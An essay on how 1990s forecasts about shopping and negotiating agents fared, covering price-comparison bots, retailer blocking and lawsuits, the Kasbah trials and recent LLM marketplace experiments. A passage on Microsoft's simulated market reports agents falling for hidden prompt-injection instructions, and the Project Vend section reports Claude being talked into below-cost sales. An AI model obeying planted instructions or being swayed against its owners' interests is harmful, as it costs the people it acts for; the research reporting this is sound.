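The 1990s forecasters said that agents would need shared standards. The industry is now writing such standards, and MCP has succeeded, so perhaps the forecasters were merely early. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*, written 25 years after the story of Lucy and Pete, makes a similar case. It argues that the original vision is closer than ever, and that semantics, agents and even ontologies are back in fashion, this time among AI researchers. It also concedes that the way to achieve the vision has to change.

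Whether the prediction failed on timing or on mechanism depends on how agents came to understand each other. Researchers in the 1990s could already send messages between computers and did not think that was the hard part. Their distinctive claim was that agents would understand each other because people had fixed the meanings in advance. MCP and A2A instead rely on the language model to work out most of the meaning. A 1990s agent put in the model's place could receive the list of an airline's tools but could not interpret the descriptions.

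The order of events also counts against the defence. The forecast was that standards would come first and make capable agents possible, but language models became capable first, and companies then wrote protocols to connect them more cheaply and dependably. Agents can also buy things without the shops' cooperation. By late November 2026, most agent orders on Forter's network went through ordinary checkout pages, even though a commerce protocol was available.

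The defence is strongest where a wrong guess is expensive. A checkout needs an exact amount, a currency and a delivery address, so commerce protocols define those fields in advance, as do the newer protocols for payment and identity. These are small ontologies for limited tasks, much like the ones Nwana and Ndumu recommended. Companies may agree on more of them if agents' mistakes prove expensive enough.

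Some parts of the forecast held up better than others. Agents can now use services from many different makers, as predicted, but through a different mechanism. The prediction that they would do so through common message formats was right but late in the case of MCP and A2A. The prediction that they would need agreed ontologies was wrong for most of the Web, though it may yet prove right for payments and other exact transactions. It is still unclear whether agents with different owners will routinely make deals with each other, as the travel agents in FIPA's example did. Most agents still deal with websites and tools rather than with other agents, and a shop whose pages any agent can read has less control over who compares its prices.

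## Shopping agents that compare prices, and the shops that block them

Many people in the 1990s expected shops to lose control over who compared their prices. In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, Bill Gates of Microsoft promised a "shopper's heaven" of plentiful information and cheap transactions. Hermans expected agents to make markets "very transparent" by showing buyers most of the suppliers, with their prices and services. He knew that some suppliers would dislike this, because they profit when buyers can't tell whether something cheaper exists, but he thought it very unlikely that they could exert much influence. Bransten wrote in *There's More to E-Commerce Than Just the Lowest Prices*, an article for The Wall Street Journal, that traditional retailers feared price wars with rivals all over the world.

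Agents were expected to lower prices by making shops undercut each other. Suppose two shops each pay $10 for a CD and sell it for $16. If every buyer has an agent that shows both prices, either shop can win all the customers by charging $15.99. The other then charges $15.98, and they continue until the price is close to $10. Hermans gave no date for the transparent market, but Janca's panel expected that by 2000 a quarter of users would trust agents to find products, so the effect on prices should have been visible soon afterwards.

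### BargainFinder and the nine CD shops

Andersen Consulting put BargainFinder on the Web in 1995. Guttman, Moukas and Maes, in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, call it the first shopping agent for comparing prices online. A user typed in a CD's title and artist. BargainFinder then sent each of nine online shops the same request a Web browser would send, found the price on the page that came back, and listed the results. Programmers had hand-written the instructions for searching each shop, which worked for nine shops but would have been very hard to maintain for hundreds.

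Three of the nine shops blocked every request from BargainFinder, which was easy because the requests all came from Andersen's own site. Guttman and colleagues explain that the shops did not want to compete on price alone. They had put effort into extra services on their websites, which BargainFinder's users never saw. About as many little-known shops asked Andersen to include them. Comparison helped only the shops that were cheap or obscure.

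Nine shops, all selling CDs, are too few to give a reliable rate of blocking. BargainFinder was also a proof of concept, and it was already defunct when Crowston and MacInnes wrote *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*. But the shops' reasons for blocking had nothing to do with CDs, and large retailers were still giving similar reasons in 2026.

### ShopBot learns to read a shop

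Robert Doorenbos, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington wanted to get rid of the hand-written instructions. *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (1997) describes their program, ShopBot, which needed only the address of a shop's home page and a little information about the kind of product, such as the names of a few popular items.

ShopBot looked for a search form on the site and searched for a nonsense word to learn what the shop's "nothing found" page looked like. It then searched for the popular items and compared the resulting pages. Anything that was the same on every page, such as the banner at the top, could not be part of a product listing, so ShopBot ignored it. It searched the rest for a repeated pattern of formatting codes that contained a price, then saved this pattern and used it for every later search at that shop.

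ShopBot could read shops' pages without understanding English because a shop usually lists all its products in the same layout. After learning the layouts, it could quickly search more than a dozen software and CD shops. In preliminary tests, people who used it found better prices and spent much less time shopping.

The researchers founded a company to sell the technology under the name Jango, and the Web portal Excite bought the company in 1997. Guttman and colleagues put Jango's success rate on randomly chosen websites at nearly 50 per cent, which was impressive for 1997.

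The original version of Jango also got around blocking by sending requests from each user's own browser, so a shop could not tell them from an ordinary customer's. Guttman and colleagues concluded that agents could read any public catalogue "whether merchants want this or not". A member of the Cypherpunks mailing list had the same idea a little earlier. In *Article on Electronic Commerce with a few too many assumptions* (1996), the member responded to a draft by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko that mentioned CD shops barring agents, and asked whether shops would have any choice as anonymity tools improved.

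### What happened to prices

The best-known test of the forecast is *Frictionless Commerce?* (2000) by Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Smith of MIT. They studied books and CDs because a given title is the same wherever it is sold. Over 15 months in 1998 and 1999, they collected more than 8,500 prices from 41 online and conventional retailers. Online prices were 9 to 16 per cent lower, depending on whether the comparison included tax, delivery and the cost of a trip to the shops.

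But online prices for the same title still differed by an average of 33 per cent for books and 25 per cent for CDs. When Brynjolfsson and Smith gave more weight to shops with more customers, the spread was smaller online than in conventional shops. This supports the forecast less than it seems to, because the spread was smaller only as a result of a few famous websites dominating online sales. The cheap, obscure shops still charged different prices, but they had too few customers to affect the weighted figure much.

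Buyers did not always choose the cheapest offer even when they could see it. In a second study, in 2001, Brynjolfsson and Smith followed 20,268 people who used a comparison site to choose books from 33 retailers. The three best-known retailers had an advantage worth $1.72 a book over generic ones. A buyer can't check in advance whether an unknown shop will deliver on time, and many people paid a little extra to avoid that risk.

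Comparison sites weakened famous shops somewhat but did not cause the collapse that retailers feared. Waldfogel and Chen (2003), in *Does Information Undermine Brand*, studied the shopping of more than 30,000 households in 1998 and 1999. People who started using price comparison sites reduced their shopping at a broad group of branded retailers by about a tenth.

Online shops continued to charge different prices for the same product after the early years of the Web. Michael Baye, John Morgan and Patrick Scholten (2004) examined four million daily prices for about a thousand electronics products on the comparison site Shopper.com. When only two shops listed a product, the lower price was on average 23 per cent below the other. With 17 shops, the gap between the two lowest prices was 3.5 per cent. More competition narrowed this gap, as the forecasters expected, but never produced a single price.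 Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Viacheslav Sheremirov and Oleksandr Talavera (2018) found that American and British prices on a large shopping platform still varied considerably between sellers in the early 2010s.

The forecast held up better for term life insurance, which pays a fixed sum if the customer dies within a fixed period, so policies differ mainly in price. Jeffrey Brown and Austan Goolsbee (2002) estimated that the growth of the Internet cut term life prices by 8 to 15 per cent in the 1990s. Prices did not fall for types of insurance that the comparison sites left out, which makes it more likely that comparison caused the drop. But the spread of prices grew at first, and shrank only as more people went online.

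The economist Hal Varian had explained in 1980 why shops' prices can keep differing even if they are easy to compare. Suppose that nobody will pay more than $16 for a CD that costs each of the two shops $10. Each shop has 30 regular customers who never compare prices, and another 40 people buy from whichever shop is cheaper. A shop can always earn 30 × $6 = $180 from its regulars by charging $16. If it undercuts its rival, it sells 70 CDs, so undercutting is worthwhile only if it makes at least $180 ÷ 70 = $2.57 on each. It will therefore never charge less than $12.57.

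The shops can't settle on any single price above that, because either could win all 40 bargain hunters by charging a cent less. Once the price falls to $12.57, a shop earns just as much by going back to $16 and selling only to its regulars, so prices keep moving between $12.57 and $16. They fall to $10 and stay there only if every customer compares prices.

### How shops made comparison harder

Many shops found ways to make price comparison less useful. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison (2009) studied shops that sold computer memory through Price Watch, a site that ranked offers by price. Customers for the cheapest memory were extremely sensitive to price, much as the forecasters had predicted. Shops responded by advertising a very low price and making up the difference with a high delivery charge, or by persuading customers who clicked on the cheap product to buy a better one. Price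 Watch limited delivery charges, but shops could still sell upgrades.

A shop can also avoid comparison by selling something nobody else has, such as a bundle or a model made only for one chain. In an experiment where people spent their own money at two competing online wine merchants, easier comparison between the merchants increased price sensitivity for wines that both sold, but not for wines that only one stocked.

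The comparison sites' business model also helped sellers. Buyers were unwilling to pay for comparisons, so the sites charged the shops. According to CyberTalk, a newspaper column on using the Web, merchants entered their own prices into Price Watch and paid to appear there. Google's product search began in 2002 with free listings, but Google made shops pay for them in 2012. A comparison site that shops pay has a reason to leave out a cheap shop that won't pay, or to give the best position to the highest bidder.

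Hermans predicted a "software economy" in which the basic way to make money would be a commission on each transaction. He was right about the commission but did not ask who would pay it or what they would expect in return. In her Edge interview, Maes warned about agents that belong to someone other than their user, and that warning fits comparison sites well.

In 2000 Amazon began letting other merchants sell on its site, so customers could compare offers without leaving. This gave them much of what BargainFinder was meant to provide, but through a program run by the shop. Amazon decided how to rank the offers, took a fee from the merchants, and later sold the best positions in its search results as advertising.

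### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

Shops that could not block an agent technically could sue its operator. The first important American case concerned Bidder's Edge, a website that let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. Most of its listings came from eBay, and it sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day.

In 1999 eBay and Bidder's Edge negotiated over a licence. eBay was willing to let Bidder's Edge search its site each time a user entered a query, but Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site continually and keep its own copy of the listings. When they could not agree, eBay blocked the internet addresses Bidder's Edge was using. Bidder's Edge then sent its requests through proxy servers to disguise their origin, and eBay sued in December.

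eBay's successful argument was "trespass to chattels", an old legal claim for interference with another's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the requests eBay received, but Judge Ronald Whyte reasoned that if he allowed one company's automated searches, others would follow, and together they might slow or crash the site. In May 2000 he ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated searches to copy eBay's listings. Bidder's Edge closed the following year, and the companies settled before any final judgment.

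The decision gave other websites a way to keep agents out, but the California Supreme Court weakened it in 2003, when it ruled in *Intel v. Hamidi* that such a claim requires damage to the computer or its operation. A website could no longer win just by arguing that harm might follow if many other agents also used its site.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its web browser Comet, which has an "Assistant" that can shop for its user. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had asked Perplexity about a year earlier to keep its agents off the site, and Perplexity had agreed but began sending them again when it released Comet.

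Amazon's main accusation was that Perplexity committed computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

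In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

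On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out because of how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the steps:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The user's own browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the browser carries them out.

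Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The hacking law applies to "whoever" gains access without permission, which the judges read as meaning a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

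Jango had used much the same arrangement three decades earlier to get past blocks. Its makers had it send requests from the customer's browser so that they would look ordinary. The judges in 2026 treated the use of the customer's browser as a legal difference as well as a technical one.

The ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Ropes & Gray points out that the result might be different for an agent that contacts the shop from its supplier's servers. This could affect the many language-model agents that run in their suppliers' data centres, which makes them more like Bidder's Edge than Comet.

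On 18 August Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to FindLaw, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

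The judges had left room for this approach by noting that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms are an agreement between Amazon and its customers. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, which draws on Perplexity's brief to the court, reports that Amazon accepted that Perplexity was not a party to them. Amazon has a clearer contract claim against the people who use Comet, but few shops want to sue their own customers. Ropes & Gray lists trespass to chattels and unfair competition as other possible claims. After *Intel v. Hamidi*, trespass would probably be hard to prove against a browser that loads pages at roughly the rate a person does.

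### Which shops admit agents in late 2026

The appeals court did not order Amazon to admit any agents, and Amazon has kept blocking them by technical means. It started with robots.txt, a public file in which a website's owner lists the crawlers that should stay away. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported six additions to Amazon's file in August 2025. Modern Retail (2025) reported that by November Amazon had added the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live pages when somebody asks a question. Crawlers can ignore the file, which EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes is not legally binding.

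On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and that Meta had refused. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent could not see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised pages, so customers see products that don't reflect their shopping history.

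That last complaint is close to what the CD shops said about BargainFinder. The complaints about passwords and identification are more specific to today's agents and may well be sincere, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep outside agents out. SiliconANGLE suggested that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue if people no longer looked at its pages. Amazon does not object to AI shopping as such, and in May 2026 it put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

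Other large retailers have made different choices. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (October 2026) is the source for most of the policies below.

| Retailer | Policy towards outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them and offers its own assistant |
| Walmart | Lets shoppers choose its products in Google's Gemini, where Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket |
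| Tapestry, which owns the fashion brand Coach | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout |
| Target | Sells through ChatGPT |
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |

Walmart lets customers start their search with an outside agent but keeps control of the sale. It can then suggest other products, and the agent can't easily compare prices for the rest of the order.

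Amazon can be stricter with agents because people go there anyway. PYMNTS reports that about 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI, yet 59.7 per cent of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. A small shop that blocked agents would be more likely to lose the sale. Many shops haven't decided whether to allow agents, and agents use their ordinary checkout pages.

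### Verdicts on the price forecast

| Part of the forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Programs collect and compare offers from many shops | Held on the loose reading; right but late on the strict one |
| Online shopping lowers prices | Held, but by less than the forecasters implied |
| Prices for the same product come together | Wrong |
| Sellers lose power over buyers | Wrong for the largest sellers |
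| Sellers who object have little influence | Wrong |

The technology arrived on time, since BargainFinder was running before Hermans finished his thesis and the public had several comparison sites by 2000. On a strict reading, the first part of the prediction came true late, because BargainFinder only answered one question, and agents that can take a purchase from a general request to an order reached the public only in the 2020s.

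The forecast that sellers would lose power is a mechanism failure. Plenty of sellers suffered, including many bookshops and nearly all CD shops, but much of their trade went to larger sellers, and buyers did not end up in charge. Hermans did better with another prediction in the same chapter, that suppliers would soon offer such similar products that they would have to compete on service instead of price. Amazon's fast delivery and easy returns were a large part of its appeal. Hermans did not foresee that good service would also give a seller the influence he thought sellers would lack.

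### What a forecaster could have seen in 1996

BargainFinder was the best clue, because a third of its shops had blocked it. Anyone who knew why could have asked which other sellers would have the same reasons and whether buyers could do without those sellers. Hermans seems to have imagined the objectors as scattered and weak. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he warned that the largest and most powerful companies would dominate if governments left everything to the market. If he had connected that warning to the shops' objections, he might have expected some of the objectors to be large.

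In the early 1980s, American Airlines and United Airlines owned the computer systems that most travel agents used to compare flights, and ranked their own flights above better ones. The American government banned this in 1984. Forecasters in the 1990s could have learned from this case that the owner of a comparison system may bias it, and that users may not notice. They could also have drawn on Varian's paper, then 16 years old, which showed that easy comparison need not produce a single price.

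Odlyzko's *The Bumpy Road of Electronic Commerce* (1996) made a better forecast. It predicted that sellers would deliberately create some of the obstacles to electronic commerce, because they could earn more by charging different customers different prices.

Forecasters would still have struggled to predict how the sellers would succeed. Six of the nine CD shops had let BargainFinder in, and Jango soon showed that a determined programmer could get past a block. A forecast that shops would win by blocking alone would have been wrong for most of the next thirty years. Famous names, delivery charges and paid listings protected sellers more than blocking did, and they worked even when shoppers could see every price.

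In all these forecasts, the shop would set a price and the agent would read it. Maes's group at MIT instead imagined agents that would negotiate the price.

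## Kasbah: agents that haggle for their owners

Kasbah was a website where people could create programs, called agents, to buy and sell things for them, such as a CD or an old bicycle. The agents found trading partners and negotiated the price. Chavez and Maes described the first version in their 1996 paper, *Kasbah*. They wanted to reinvent the classified advertisement. Existing websites helped people find adverts, but buyers and sellers still had to contact each other and negotiate, and Chavez and Maes pointed out that many people dislike talking to strangers. They also hoped that agents would get better prices than their owners could, because a program can deal with more people in the same time.

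In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues expected agent marketplaces to lower transaction costs, meaning the time, money and worry that go into making a deal. They thought that if selling became easy enough, people would sell more of what they no longer wanted, and society would reuse more goods. They were unsure what would happen to brokers once agents took over matching buyers with sellers. By 1998 Guttman and colleagues were bolder and predicted that lower costs and new kinds of deals would "revolutionize electronic commerce", though nobody in the group gave a date for any of these changes.

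### How a Kasbah agent set its price

The owner of a selling agent described the item and chose a starting price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline and one of three price curves. The agent lowered its asking price to the minimum by the deadline. An "anxious" agent did this at a steady rate, a "greedy" one kept its price high until near the deadline, and a "cool-headed" one followed a curve between the two. Buying agents worked in reverse, raising their offers towards a limit.

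The 1996 paper only describes the curves, but Chavez (1997), in *Kasbah*, a thesis on the project, gives the formula:

price = starting price − (time elapsed ÷ time allowed)^N × (starting price − lowest price)

The exponent N is 1 for an anxious agent, 2 for a cool-headed one and 3 for a greedy one. Suppose a seller wants 100 for a camera, would accept 40, and has six hours to sell it. After three hours, the anxious agent has lowered the price by half of the 60 between the two prices, the cool-headed agent by a quarter and the greedy agent by an eighth.

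| Hours elapsed | Anxious | Cool-headed | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| 3 | 70 | 85 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 58.3 | 65.3 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If a buyer's agent starts by offering 40 and raises its offer steadily to 80 over the same six hours, it matches the anxious seller's price after 3 hours and 36 minutes, at 64. It would take more than an hour longer to match the greedy seller's price, at about 71. The greedy seller would earn about 7 more, but only if no other seller made a deal with the buyer in the meantime.

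In the version the group tested in October 1996, agents could send each other only two kinds of message: a request for the other agent's current price, and a binding offer, which the other agent accepted or refused. Before making an offer, an agent checked the marketplace for the possible partner with the best price. If a buyer was already offering more than the seller was asking, the seller took the higher price. An agent's curve could not change in response to other agents, so there was little haggling in the usual sense. Chavez kept the agents this simple because owners would have to be able to predict what an agent would do before they trusted it with a sale.

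### The trial of 30 October 1996

The Media Laboratory tried Kasbah on 171 visitors from industry during a one-day symposium. Each visitor received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. They could trade nine kinds of goods, including mugs, cameras and boxes of chocolates, and at the end of the day they could exchange 70 bits for a bottle of wine. Visitors created agents at 20 computers around the building and carried pagers that alerted them when an agent had made a deal.

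Between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. they created 625 agents, 510 of which made deals. Each deal needed a buying agent and a selling agent, so there were about 255 deals. The organisers made some of the late deals by adding their own agents shortly before the close to get rid of leftover goods.

The owners did much of the work themselves. On average, each visitor created fewer than four agents but changed or deleted agents 6.5 times. This makes it hard to tell how well the three curves worked. For most goods, the most patient buying agents were the most likely to make a deal, when they should have been the least likely. Chavez and colleagues suspected that owners had changed the prices by hand, and Chavez thought some had become frustrated with their slow agents.

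In the middle of the day somebody spread a false rumour that everyone would receive a free watch. Owners hurried to lower the offers of their watch-buying agents, and the price of watches collapsed. It recovered once people learned the truth. Owners had to listen to the news and decide what a watch was worth, because their agents had no information about the rumour and only followed their price curves.

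Some visitors bought more than they could pay for. A visitor with 50 bits could create three agents and allow each to spend 50, and the agents had no information about one another. Some visitors had counted on selling something first, and others had assumed they could get credit. Chavez and colleagues had considered linking agents so that the others would stop when one bought something, but decided this would take too long to explain to visitors.

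The owners were supposed to meet at a "transaction centre" to swap the goods for the money. If only one of them came, the staff completed that half of the deal from their own stock of goods and bits. They also paid sellers whose buyers had run out of money. This saved busy visitors from waiting, but it removed the main risk of buying from a stranger. The trial therefore shows that simple agents could match buyers with sellers and agree on prices, but not that people would honour those deals. It also did not test whether sellers would describe their goods honestly, because the organisers had supplied all the goods.

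### Real books and real money at MIT

A longer trial removed most of these protections. On 3 February 1998 the group opened a new version to everyone at MIT, who could use it to trade their own books and recorded music for real money. There was no transaction centre, so owners had to arrange the exchange by e-mail, and they could rate each other afterwards. Smith (1998) reported the results that May in *Kasbah@MIT*. The 719 people who joined created many agents, but the agents made so few deals that Smith called the results "quantitatively inconclusive".

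The most likely reason is that there were too few matches. In 1996, anyone who wanted a mug would accept any mug, but in 1998 a student selling a Crowded House album had to find another student who wanted that album, at a price both could accept, before the deadline. Smith compared the site to classified adverts, where most items never sell, and recognised that a marketplace needs many popular goods before it can attract traders.

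The technology also held the trial back. To allow for typing errors, the program treated two titles as the same if they were at least 66 per cent alike. Smith noted that "physics" and "psychics" look similar to a computer, so the agents had to ask their owners to check each match. The agents took turns on one server, so with several hundred of them, two agents needed several minutes to complete a deal. Owners who logged in often found that little had happened.

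### What buyers and sellers used instead

Consumers did adopt one simple trading agent. Smith credited eBay as the first site to offer a "Bid Agent", which automatically raised a buyer's bid, up to a limit, whenever somebody else bid more. Suppose one bidder is willing to pay $30 for a lamp and another $50, and bids go up by $1. The agent stops bidding for the first person at $30 and bids $31 for the second, who wins the lamp for $19 less than their limit.

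Like a Kasbah agent, this program had a limit and a deadline, but it competed with other buyers instead of bargaining with the seller. It also did not have to match descriptions, only compare numbers, because people found the lamp and read about it themselves.

eBay introduced its "Buy It Now" button in 2000, and most online sellers gradually moved from auctions to fixed prices. *Auctions versus Posted Prices in Online Markets* (Einav, Farronato, Levin and Sundaresan, 2018) describes the choice as one between discovering the right price through competition and the convenience of buying immediately. It found that sellers changed mainly because buyers' demand for auctions had fallen relative to fixed prices.

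People still haggle over second-hand goods themselves, by messaging each other on sites such as Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace or by making offers on eBay. An eBay seller can also have the site automatically accept offers above one price and refuse those below another. This is close to a Kasbah selling agent that has a lowest acceptable price but doesn't lower its asking price over time.

Transaction costs fell and people reused more goods, as hoped, but negotiating agents contributed very little. Online trade in second-hand goods grew enormously because of searchable listings, photographs, ratings and payment services. Brokers did not disappear either, and eBay became one, charging sellers for bringing them buyers.

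### Securities and online advertising

Chavez and Maes also mentioned stock markets and auctions as possible uses for Kasbah, and agents later traded on a huge scale in both. The suggestion showed only modest foresight, because programs had been trading shares since the 1980s and were partly blamed for the 1987 crash. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that estimates typically put high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at half or more of all share trading.

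Other programs do a job much closer to Kasbah's. For example, a pension fund can tell a program to sell 600,000 shares by the end of the day for at least $40 each. Without further instructions, the program sells the shares a few at a time to avoid pushing down the price. It is a software agent even on the strict reading. Unlike a Kasbah agent, it usually adjusts its pace to what others in the market are doing.

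These markets suited agents partly because the goods are standard. One ordinary share in Intel is the same as any other, and a short code identifies it, so nobody has to work out whether two descriptions match. Frequent trading also helps justify the expense of building and supervising an agent. A fund may trade thousands of times a day, whereas a household sells a bicycle once in several years.

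Stock markets also enforce their deals. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade, so the seller needn't worry whether a particular buyer will pay. Kasbah's transaction centre provided the same service for mugs, except that a clearing house makes its members put up money against their losses. American brokers must check customers' orders against credit limits before the orders reach the market, which prevents the kind of overspending seen at the symposium.

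Even so, a badly instructed agent can do serious damage. On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs began rapidly trading the contracts with each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. Kasbah required every agent to have a price limit, so an owner could not have made this mistake there.

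Online advertising has even more trades. When someone opens a Web page, an exchange sends a description of the empty advertising space to many bidding programs, which have about a tenth of a second to reply. Each advertiser gives its program a daily budget and a goal, such as spending no more than $20 on advertising per sale. Most spaces sell for a fraction of a cent to a few cents, too little to justify paying a person to bid on each one. The industry has agreed on standard banner sizes and a common message format, and the exchange collects the money. Advertising space is less uniform than shares, though, because the only viewer may be a program posing as a person.

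### Microsoft's simulated market

Language models have revived the idea of agents that bargain over ordinary purchases. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market where some agents acted for customers and others for businesses. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. If a customer wanted empanadas from a restaurant with free parking, the customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received proposals and paid for one.

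The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement, and that value was twice the usual price of the items. Suppose the empanadas usually cost $10, so their value is $20. An agent that pays $9 for them at a restaurant with free parking scores 11, but it scores −9 if it pays the same price at a restaurant without parking.

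When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total score by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The figure for GPT-5 may overstate the drop, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

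All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. If real agents behaved this way, businesses would compete on speed instead of price or quality. Chavez reports that agents in an early version of Kasbah similarly accepted any price within their owner's limit, even if a better one was available, until a change to the negotiating code fixed the problem. A developer today could make a comparable change by having an agent collect several proposals before it chooses.

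The researchers also gave some restaurants fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions for the customers' agents. Microsoft reports that the agents were vulnerable to both psychological persuasion and prompt injection. All these models are at least a year old, so newer ones may do better on every part of the test.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. In the first phase Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

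The second phase used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds.

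Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Both agents were ready to fix a price for a large delivery of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspected that training the models to be helpful had made them act more like a friend who wants to be nice than a business.

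A Kasbah selling agent handled only prices, so no argument from a buyer could make it go below its owner's limit. A language-model agent can also bargain over a repair, a delivery date or a bulk order, but it can be swayed by a bad argument. Fixed limits outside the model, such as a minimum price enforced by the checkout software, would combine some of the advantages of both.

### Claude as a trader for 69 employees

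Anthropic's other trial was much closer to Kasbah. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude bought and sold second-hand goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted adverts and bargained in ordinary language on the company's messaging system, and their owners could not intervene or approve a deal.

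The agents had more than 500 items to trade and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. They coped easily with descriptions that Kasbah could not have handled, such as those of a broken folding bicycle, a laboratory-grown ruby and a free day with somebody's dog. They also made mistakes that an owner would have caught, such as buying one owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

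Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged items based on only one of them. In two of the versions, it randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, its most powerful model at the time, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because half the items sold for $12 or less. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

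People did not notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Was trust a greater obstacle than technology?

Chavez and colleagues concluded from Kasbah that users' trust, more than AI technology, would limit how sophisticated trading agents could become. They thought people would accept such agents only if the agents' behaviour was easy to understand and control. Guttman and colleagues repeated the claim in 1998.

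The evidence for this claim was thin. Chavez had reached this view after an earlier trial in which about ten students and a faculty member, all from the same research group, traded playing cards for two days to build the best poker hand. They wanted to understand their agents and asked for more information about the market instead of cleverer behaviour, but many were also disappointed that the agents were so simple. The symposium could not test the claim properly because it had no complex agents for comparison and nobody could lose real money.

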